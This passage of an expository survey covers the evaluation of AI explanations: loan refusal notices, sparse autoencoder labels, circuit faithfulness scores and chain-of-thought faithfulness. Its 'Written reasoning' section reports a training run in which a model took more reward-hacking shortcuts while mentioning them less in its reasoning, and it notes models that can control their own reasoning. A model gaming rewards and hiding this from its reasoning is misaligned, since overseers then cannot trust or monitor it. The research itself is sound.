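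- *A group with empty explanations.* In the chess experiment, empty explanations improved practice scores. A comparison with no explanation can't show whether an improvement comes from what the explanation contains.
- *Cases where the model is wrong.* The two explanations of meals led to similar accuracy when the AI was right and very different accuracy when it was wrong. Researchers should report the two results separately, because an average can hide the difference.
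- *A real task.* The guessing task gave no warning that one explanation would lead people to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

A fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) meets most of these requirements. Participants see a claim and an AI's verdict on it, and decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also get one of two types of explanation, and others get none. The AI is sometimes wrong, and its certainty varies. No group gets empty explanations, so any benefit over no explanation could come partly from having something to read.

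A study of refusal notices could meet all four requirements. Suppose participants play the applicant with four problems, who has a score of 9.5 and needs 6 or less to get the loan. They can correct one entry on their record. One group gets the notice that lists the delinquency and the inquiries, and the other gets a notice saying only that their record did not meet the lender's standards. Correcting the delinquency lowers the score to 6.5 and correcting the inquiries lowers it to 7, so nobody who follows the first notice gets the loan. Correcting either the short history or the high utilization lowers it to 5.5, so people with the second notice who pick an entry at random would get the loan half the time.

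In this task the empty notice does better than the accurate one, which a satisfaction survey might not show. But if participants could correct two entries, any choice would get them the loan and the notices would seem equally good. The task therefore has to match what applicants can do, and few can quickly lengthen a genuinely short credit history. Some records should also contain errors, so that the study can measure whether a notice helps people find them.

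## Explanations of language models

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Attribution methods can show which earlier tokens affected a prediction, but much recent research looks inside the network instead. Of the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined for *Position*, 31 percent were about concept-based explanations and 19 percent about *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Feature attribution, the most common type in Nauta and colleagues' review of papers up to 2020, came third at 18 percent.

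Two of the main products of this research are features, which are meant to correspond to concepts inside the model, and circuits, which are parts of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is a third kind of explanation.

### Features and their labels

As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. (These features are patterns inside the model, unlike input features such as income.) In the basic design, training minimises

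‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* · (sum of the strengths of the active features),

where *x* is the original list and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of it. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features active. A dictionary might contain 65,000 features, of which between 20 and 200 are typically active at once.

Nobody can label 65,000 features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to score the labels. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. It then gets a new set of passages, some that activate the feature and some chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate the feature. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

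Researchers can test a feature's label with a guessing task like the ones Hase and Bansal gave to students, but with a language model as the participant. A high score shows that the label describes when the feature is active, but the feature could still have no effect on anything written by the model being explained.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of score the way Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps. They replaced the parameters of language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized networks, and had another language model label and score 100 features from each SAE. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scores separated the two versions better in small models, such as one with 70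 million parameters.

A randomized network can get high scores because a given word still produces the same activations each time it enters the network, so an SAE can find a feature for that word that is easy to label. When Heap and colleagues represented each word by new random noise every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found a difference the label scores did not capture: features in later layers were less tied to single tokens in the trained models, but mostly stayed tied to one or a few in the randomized networks.

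Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may have explained the random networks correctly, since those networks may do little more than pass on the structure of their input. If so, the labels are correct, but a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting scores for a randomized network alongside those for the real one.

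### Better scores and worse features

SAEBench compares over 200 SAEs of seven designs using eight measures. Some measures test whether features separate concepts cleanly. One of these, RAVEL, changes the features for "Paris" to make the model place the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, label scores and reconstruction generally improved, but most designs got worse at separating concepts. One reason is *feature absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE can keep fewer features active by learning one for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig". The second feature might get the label "mammals" and a good score, because few of the test passages would be about pigs. A researcher who used it to find everything the model represents about mammals would miss pigs without knowing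 it.

The main exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together. It was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstruction, the traditional measure of quality, but did best on five measures of how well features detect and separate concepts. Simpler methods without SAEs did better than SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks, which comparing only SAEs would not have shown. Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

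In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests and found two too unreliable to use. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has confused profession with gender, removes the features most associated with gender, and checks whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. The other, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features for one profession and checks that classifiers for the others still work. When 500 features were removed, both scores fell as an SAE received more training, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

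The Matryoshka design had come first on five measures, including these two. Its lead on the other three still counts in its favour, although Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption measure.

The measures also agreed less when the SAEs were similar and therefore harder to choose between. The average correlation between the measures' rankings was 0.44 for four SAEs with deliberately large differences, but only 0.08, or almost no agreement, for four similar ones. Researchers usually face a choice closer to the second.

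Label scores did well on one part of the audit, since scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds gave nearly the same result each time. But repeatable scores aren't necessarily valid. Checking validity requires a model whose true features are known, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data for this purpose in *SynthSAEBench*. One SAE design reconstructed the data better by exploiting noise, without learning the true features. Label scores can't be checked this way, because the artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe.

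### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

Consider the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". A good language model continues with "Mary". Researchers have identified a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that is supposed to do this. To test it, they disable the rest of the network and see how much of the behaviour remains. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the usual formula for this circuit:

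faithfulness = 100 × (gap with only the circuit) / (gap in the full model),

where the gap is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". (This is Joseph Miller, not Tim Miller, who surveyed the social sciences.) If the gap is 4 in the full model and 3.5 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 87.5 percent. It can exceed 100 percent if the disabled parts were working against the right answer.

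Researchers can't just delete the rest of the network, because the circuit needs inputs from it. They replace the missing signals with zeros, with their averages over many sentences, or with signals from a different sentence, such as one about Gary, Nora and Naomi. The choice of replacement changes the circuit's task. If every test sentence ends just before a name, the average signals still indicate that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. With zeros, the circuit may also have to work out that a name is needed. Joseph Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

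The formula for faithfulness also varies. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from an altered sentence, restores the circuit's original signals, and subtracts the altered sentence's gap from both the numerator and the denominator. If that gap is 1 and the others are again 4 and 3.5, faithfulness is (3.5 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 83 percent. The study accepts the smallest circuit that reaches 85 percent, so this circuit would fail, although it would pass under the first formula.

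Researchers must also choose whether to test the specific connections in a circuit or only the components they join. Testing only the components and keeping all their outgoing connections is easier, but according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) it can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components can use connections outside the circuit. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits in six ways, partly because a single score can reverse the ranking of methods. One checks whether different samples of data yield the same circuit.

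### When the score prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score. They took published circuits for four tasks and swapped some of their parts for parts from elsewhere in the network to make many circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its next-token probabilities matched the full model's. Then they measured each circuit's performance on 100 new prompts, replacing missing signals with signals from other prompts. For three of the four tasks, performance meant giving the same answers as the full model.

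The table shows how often the faithfulness score preferred the circuit that performed worse.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, as with John and Mary | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a year so that it is later than another | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing the documentation of a computer program | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
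| Predicting a letter of an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros, the score for the year task identified the better circuit no more often than chance. When it ranked the worse circuit higher, that circuit's performance was on average 25.5 percentage points below the other's.

The table exaggerates the advantage of using signals from other prompts, because the performance test used them too. Measuring performance with zeros might have produced a different ranking. The year task is also an exception to the rule about performance, because Geng and colleagues counted later years as correct whether or not the full model gave the same answer. A circuit could therefore do well by being more accurate than the model it was meant to explain. But the acronym task did measure agreement with the full model, and replacing signals with zeros raised the error rate there too.

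Circuits found by automated methods had the same problem. Across four methods, the worse circuit received the higher faithfulness score in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, even when the replacement signals came from other prompts. The methods use these scores to search for circuits, so a better search could find circuits that suit the replacement signals rather than the model's normal operation. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases where it had been consistently wrong. Geng and colleagues had selected those cases, so the result supports their account of the cause but doesn't show how common that cause is.

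### Written reasoning

Features need labels and circuits need expert interpretation, but a model's written reasoning, often called its *chain of thought*, is already in plain language. This makes it readable and often plausible, but not necessarily faithful.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess applications. The model writes that the applicant has missed a payment and should be refused. One way to test this reasoning is to change a detail it doesn't mention, such as the applicant's district. If the decision changes, the reasoning left out a factor that affected it. Another is to delete the sentence about the missed payment and let the model continue from there. If the decision stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that sentence.

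The same reasoning can pass one of these tests and fail the other, because they measure different things. If the district affects which problems the model writes about, and the decision then follows from what it has written, the reasoning would pass the deletion test but fail the test that changes the district. Reasoning that mentions everything that matters would fail the deletion test but pass the other if the model would reach the same decision without writing anything.

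Similar tests do conflict in practice. In the 2026 study of in-context learning, two tests of explanations written by language models disagreed roughly as often as unrelated tests might. Anyone who reports that a model's reasoning is faithful therefore has to say which test it passed.

Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good grade without doing the task as intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements:

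| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. Google could tell this was wrong because it also checked the solutions for shortcuts.

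How much less open the reasoning appears to have become also depends heavily on the measure. Suppose the number of shortcuts taken rose in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, so that for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken without mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That is a fall of 10 percent, compared with 61 percent for the count of terms. The difference may be because the model discussed each shortcut in fewer words, or because the count included discussion of shortcuts it didn't take.

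In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which might have appeared anyway. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

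Some models also have considerable control over their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist. A model with this ability might write faithful reasoning in one setting and not in another, so a good result on a faithfulness test may not hold in other settings.

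### Virtues of a good explanation

Two research groups studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and proposed different mechanisms. Both explanations seemed valid, but they were inconsistent. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs general criteria for choosing between explanations. They propose a set of *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

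Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework combines four approaches from the philosophy of science. Under the Bayesian approach, an explanation is better the more probable it makes the data. The second, from Thomas Kuhn, adds consistency, simplicity and *fruitfulness*, or success in predicting new data. The third, from David Deutsch, requires explanations to be testable and hard to vary. The fourth, which follows Carl Hempel, favors explanations that appeal to general laws. To count as an explanation in the framework, an account must be testable and describe a chain of causes inside the network. Among explanations that meet both requirements, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important qualities.

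Most of the virtues have formulas. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(probability of the data given *E*) − complexity of *E*.

Suppose the first term is −20 and the complexity is 10, for a total of −30. If adding an exception raised the first term to −15 and the complexity to 12, the total would rise to −27. The original explanation would be easy to vary, because a small change improves it.

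Another formula, for *co-explanation*, compares the joint probability an explanation gives to all the observations with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one. Suppose an explanation gives each of two surprising outputs a probability of one half, but implies that they always occur together. Their joint probability is then one half, while the product is one quarter, and the difference is the credit the explanation gets for connecting the outputs.

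These criteria reveal weaknesses that the usual scores miss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise SAE explanations because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary without a clear justification, and because some features have little effect on the model's output. Such explanations may be too easy to vary. Circuit explanations are better at identifying causes, but researchers usually study circuits one at a time, without general principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

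The best method in their assessment is *compact proofs*, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that the model gets at least a certain share of answers right. Running the model on every possible input would also prove this, but the proof would be enormous and require no understanding of the model. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a guarantee nearly as strong. Nobody yet knows how to make this work for much larger models.

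The framework still requires choosing a formula. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to measure simplicity and acknowledge that these measures may rank explanations differently. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with an infinitely large dictionary that represents every activation perfectly with a single feature. This SAE is as simple as possible if simplicity means having few active features, but a full description of its dictionary would be infinitely long. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer a measure based on description length, and call the right definition of simplicity an open question.

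It is also debatable how far simplicity indicates truth. On Lombrozo's alien planet, the explanation with one disease was simpler but could be much less likely. Readers could use the Bayesian part of the framework to avoid favoring such an explanation if they knew the probabilities, but these are rarely known for the mechanisms inside a language model. When virtues such as accuracy and simplicity conflict, the framework identifies the trade-off but does not resolve it.

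### Judging explanations by their usefulness

A more radical alternative is to drop such criteria and judge an explanation only by whether it helps someone do something, such as fix a bug or remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead treat usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness, which they weigh with the other virtues. In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to concentrate on whether explanations help with specific tasks, while still measuring properties like faithfulness. They exempt research on models' internals that aims at scientific understanding.

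The best argument for the radical view is that usefulness gives researchers a clear signal of progress. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) design can get better at reconstruction for years without helping anyone, and SAEBench's comparisons with simpler methods show that this is a real concern. With a practical test, researchers also don't have to agree on what simplicity is.

But practical tests need checking too. The two tests that failed Chanin's audit were both based on a practical technique for removing unwanted correlations from classifiers. A method can also succeed for reasons unrelated to whether its explanations are true, as with Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights, and may then fail on the next task.

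An explanation's usefulness can also change during training. At the start of Google's training run, the model's written reasoning mentioned about 89 percent of its shortcuts, so reading it would have been a good way to catch them. By the end, it mentioned about 64 percent. Testing usefulness at the start would not have warned of this drop. Examining why the model mentioned its shortcuts, and whether training would discourage this, might have.

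## Proposals for evaluating explanations without agreement

Lenders have to send refusal notices whether or not researchers agree on what makes an explanation good. Some researchers want evaluators to start with a precise question whose answer can be checked. Others want evidence that an explanation helps a particular person with a particular task. A third group asks only that evaluators disclose their choices, and a fourth would rather not explain opaque models to users at all.

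### Writing the question down first

Haufe and colleagues blame much of the confusion on the order in which researchers work. They usually invent a method and then look for purposes it might serve, so the method ends up defining the problem it solves. Haufe and colleagues would reverse this order:

1. Find out what the people concerned need to know.
2. Turn those needs into formal problems, with requirements that a correct answer must meet.
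3. Design methods to solve these problems.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data with a known right answer.
6. Improve other qualities, such as stability.

For the refused loan, the question might be "Which single correction would get this applicant approved?" Either the short history or the high utilization would be a right answer, because correcting either one is enough to bring the score under the cut-off. The delinquency would be a wrong answer, even though it has the highest Shapley value and would be the right answer to "Which problem accounts for the largest share of the score?" To test an explanation method on the first question, an evaluator would generate many artificial applicants and scoring rules, run the method on each, and count how often the method named a correction that worked.

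The best argument for formalization is that it may help two evaluators who can't agree on whether a notice is faithful see that they are asking different questions, each with a right answer.

Formalizing a question can also show that the available data aren't enough to answer it. Haufe and colleagues describe work by Karimi and colleagues on recourse, which treats following advice as a change that may have side effects. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card lowers their utilization but also has less in savings. Karimi and colleagues showed that finding the right change generally requires complete knowledge of how the features affect each other, which a lender's records can't provide. They then developed methods that need only partial knowledge.

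Haufe and colleagues also propose the *statistical association property*, which a method has if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the target. In their example of a model that adds *x₂* to *x₁* only to cancel out contamination, a method with this property must give *x₂* no importance. A standard faithfulness test would instead favour a method that gives *x₂* importance, because the model becomes less accurate without it.

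Haufe and colleagues consider the property necessary for checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change. A refused applicant probably doesn't need it. If *x₂* is a credit record entry that someone typed wrongly, the mistake affects the score whether or not *x₂* is associated with default. An explanation that gave *x₂* no importance would hide the mistake. Haufe and colleagues accept that counterfactuals can identify changes that alter a model's output, but warn that the same changes may not affect the real outcome. That warning matters more to a debt adviser who wants the applicant to be able to repay.

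The main weakness of formalization is that someone has to choose the formal problem. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can readily prove that a formalization captures what people wanted, and they suggest that teams from several disciplines seek consensus. Much of the original disagreement could return when those teams try to agree.

Passing a test on constructed data is also weaker evidence than failing one. A method that fails on a simple problem with a known answer isn't reliable in general, but one that passes may still fail on real data. Haufe and colleagues say such tests provide only "partial validation" because they can't cover every realistic condition. Researchers have made the tests more realistic by adding artificial lesions to real brain scans. A lender could apply artificial scoring rules to real credit records, but its actual model might still contain an interaction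 that none of those rules included.

### Starting from the person and the task

In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to define the problem first, but they give more weight to whether explanations help people. A saliency map might correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help them decide what to do about it. A counterfactual can be perfectly faithful to the model but useless to someone if it requires an impossible change, such as becoming younger.

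One proposal is *task-grounded objective evaluation*. Researchers would hypothesize that a property of explanations, such as stability, is useful for a particular task, then test this with people doing that task. A formula could then replace some of these tests, but only if it predicted how well people did the task.

Suppose the user is the refused applicant, who can correct one entry before reapplying. The table compares the two established measures with the result the applicant cares about.

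| Reasons in the notice | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Listed corrections that would bring approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilization | 4 | 5.5 | 2 of 2 |
| Short history and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 1 of 2 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 0 of 2 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the most useful notice last and sufficiency ranks the useless one first, so on this evidence neither could replace a test with applicants. Counting the corrections that would work is more promising, but it would also need checking, since applicants may not understand the notice or be able to act on it.

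If a notice fails such a test, the lender needs to know why. *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Speith and Langer, 2023) recommends evaluating the information in an explanation, the understanding it produces, and whether people achieve their goals. The lender would compare the notice with the model, ask applicants which correction would work, and record who got the loan. If it only recorded who got the loan, it couldn't tell whether the notice was false or applicants had misread it.

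Moshkovitz and colleagues turn their argument into a checklist for research papers:

- *Definition*: does the paper say precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what use?
- *Falsifiable claims*: could an experiment show that the main claim is wrong?
- *Faithfulness*: does the paper test faithfulness in a way that suits its aim, and not just show a convincing picture?
- *Application*: does it describe a concrete use, and not just a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
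- *Evaluation in context*: does it test the explanations on people in the intended setting, or use a substitute validated for that task?

They also answer objections. To the objection that current methods are too flawed to build foundations on, they reply that foundations mean clear goals and evaluations, which can also apply to future methods. Another objection is that developing new methods quickly brings practical benefits sooner. They consider this shortsighted because clear principles would save researchers from dead ends. This reply is less convincing, since an engineer who finds a bug today has benefited even if the method has no theory behind it. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues aren't asking researchers to stop developing methods.

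The third objection is that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving, while researchers in explainable AI have no equally clear sign of progress. This is their strongest reply, and the conflicts between measures of faithfulness support it.

The main difficulty with basing evaluations on how an explanation will be used is that their results may not build on one another. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject a single universal benchmark because users and tasks differ so much. But even a small change to the task can change the result, for example when the applicant can correct two entries instead of one, or when Buçinca and colleagues' participants made their own decisions instead of guessing the AI's.

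Results could still accumulate among similar uses. For example, ten lenders could compare their notices if they gave applicants the same task and measured success in the same way. Guidelines for one kind of data would also help. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 65 papers on tabular data, the kind lenders use, identifies 20 criteria, and explains when and how to evaluate each one. In one of its scenarios, a company wants to know whether the features in an explanation are enough to produce a prediction and whether each feature is necessary. The paper treats these as separate properties, which would prevent some of the confusion between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

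### Reporting the choices

Gipiškis and Kurasova's more modest proposal, the XAI Evaluation Card (May 2026), is a form for researchers to fill in when they introduce a new measure. They drew on 11 surveys and found five recurring problems. Researchers often don't say which property a measure targets or in what context its results are valid. Few test how sensitive or stable a new measure is, and they rarely discuss conflicts with other measures. Some measures also come without software.

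The table shows most of the card's fields and how Gipiškis and Kurasova filled them in for the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked features one by one. The last column shows what a lender might write if it used comprehensiveness to choose a refusal notice.

| Field | Deletion test | Comprehensiveness of a refusal notice |
|---|---|---|
| Target property | faithfulness | faithfulness |
| Grounding level | functionally grounded (no people) | functionally grounded (no people) |
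| Context | explanations of single outputs, for pictures and text | notices with two reasons |
| Assumptions | whatever replaces the removed features is meaningful | the approved profile is a fair replacement for the applicant's values |
| Validation evidence | results depend heavily on the replacement | no tests with applicants |
| Gaming risk | choosing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural | naming half of an interaction to get credit for all 4 points |
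| Known failure cases | strongly correlated features | a penalty that either of two problems can trigger |
| If measures conflict | prefer deletion to insertion when looking for features the model needs | prefer it to sufficiency when looking for problems the score depended on |
| Limitations | may measure how the model handles missing data | does not show which single correction would bring approval |

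The best argument for the card is that researchers can use it without first agreeing on an ideal, since it doesn't require any particular measure or kind of test. Someone who read the lender's card would learn that the lender had a choice between measures and had never tested its notices on applicants.

The card has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better, and a reader who guessed wrong would rank the methods in reverse order. Gipiškis and Kurasova's example describes a good result on the deletion test as a "high" score, but researchers usually measure the area under the curve of the model's falling confidence, where lower is better.

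The card's main weakness is that it discloses the choice without limiting it. A lender could fill in an equally honest card for sufficiency and send a different notice. Gipiškis and Kurasova acknowledge that the card doesn't settle which properties explanations should have, or whether "faithfulness" in one paper means the same as "fidelity" in another.

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability that addresses some of the vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2025). It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so a system could be explainable to an engineer but not to a loan applicant. The specification sorts methods by the form of the explanation and the technical approach, and sorts people's needs by qualities such as their expertise and the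 completeness and depth they require. Its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. A lender could use it to specify the audience and type of explanation, but would still have to decide which two reasons to give.

### Avoiding explanations of opaque models

Rudin would change the model instead of choosing between explanations of it. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that organisations be allowed to use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives only if they prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The lender would have to compare its model with scorecards and other interpretable models on past loans, and use one of those if it predicted repayment about as well.

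The best argument for using a model as its own explanation is that the explanation then can't misrepresent the model. The model in the loan example is short enough to print, and an applicant who had its penalties and cut-off could work out the effect of every correction. The lender would still have to choose the principal reasons for its notice, but the applicant could see what the notice left out.

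The rule leaves open how close "similarly accurate" has to be. Half a percentage point of accuracy might be worth a lot of money to a lender. Failing to find an accurate, readable model also doesn't prove that none exists.

It is also unclear what counts as understandable. A March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification says that an inherently interpretable model holds its decision process "in an intelligible way", and that models with millions of parameters usually don't qualify. That leaves a wide range of models open to dispute. Speith and Langer found no agreed standard for how large an understandable model can be, and note that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones.

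Even a very simple model can be misleading. Someone who saw the formula *x₁* + *x₂* could conclude that a high *x₂* is evidence of a high target, although *x₂* has no association with the target. If the features were independent, that conclusion could be correct. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing about its data. This is a good objection to reading a scorecard as a theory of why people default, but a weaker objection to using one to show applicants how the lender scored them.

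Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where feasible. But they note that language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only way to study them.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose that developers stop relying on post-hoc explanations to earn users' trust. Experts would instead test a system's outputs, certify its performance and keep checking it. People would rely on the certificate much as they rely on paracetamol, which passed clinical tests although scientists don't fully understand how it works. Developers would still study models' internals, but wouldn't present the results as explanations of the world. The proposal also calls for research into when AI produces genuine knowledge, and for systems that suit different groups of users.

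Their most ambitious argument is a dilemma about post-hoc explanations, which often use a second, simpler model to describe the original model. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was understandable and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, they say, a third model has to explain the relationship between the two, and so on without end.

The second half of this argument is weak. If a simple model matches the lender's decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants, anyone can count the 50 mismatches without a third model. The lender can test a counterfactual without even a second model, by changing the utilization figure and running the original model again to see whether it approves the loan.

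Their practical case is stronger. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help clinicians recognise the bias. This is good evidence against relying on explanations to catch a bad model. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the explanations did harm, because that would require a comparison with the same AI without explanations.

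For the refused loan, credit experts would test the model on past borrowers and certify it. But a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its records can't show whether this refusal was a mistake. Good overall performance also doesn't rule out an error in one applicant's record. A loan officer could go through the record with the applicant, but would need to know which entries had affected the decision, and so would still need an explanation.

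Afroogh and colleagues recognise other risks, including biased experts, delays, and powerful interests gaining control of certification. They also reject the compromise of having experts check explanations, because an expert's approval doesn't make an unfaithful explanation true. That is right if the experts judge only whether an explanation looks reasonable, but experts who can query the model can check some of the explanation's claims directly.

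### Combining the proposals

Many of these proposals are compatible. A lender could first check whether a scorecard was accurate enough. If it wasn't, the lender could decide what applicants need to do with the notice, state that as a formal question, test methods on artificial records and then on applicants, and publish a card describing its measures. Meanwhile, experts could certify the model's overall performance. Several researchers have also worked on more than one of the proposals. Haufe, for example, also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI*.

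An evaluator still has to decide what to do when the tests conflict. Haufe and colleagues don't accept human judgement as sufficient validation, because people can reject correct explanations and accept wrong ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that a precise formula can be meaningless in practice unless someone links it to a task. If a lender's notice is accurate but doesn't help applicants, the lender can try rewording it or naming different reasons. If the notice helps them but misdescribes the model, US law rules it out, because lenders must give accurate reasons. No such rule covers a tool that helps a doctor make better diagnoses, so the evaluator would have to decide how much an inaccurate explanation matters.

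The evaluator also has to choose between explaining the model, for an applicant checking for errors, and explaining the world, for a researcher studying why people default, and can't use a benchmark or certificate to make that choice.

There is little evidence so far that the newer proposals improve explanations. Haufe and colleagues cite partial examples of their steps, including methods that did better on benchmarks with known answers, but no case in which someone followed the whole process and users benefited. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that earlier papers have met each item on their checklist, though perhaps none has met them all. They don't test whether papers that meet more items produce more useful explanations. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest introducing their card at workshops and adding it to the reproducibility checklists of major conferences, but report no uptake. Afroogh and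 colleagues list Miller's evaluative AI among approaches that they say work better than explanations, but experiments on it have given mixed results.
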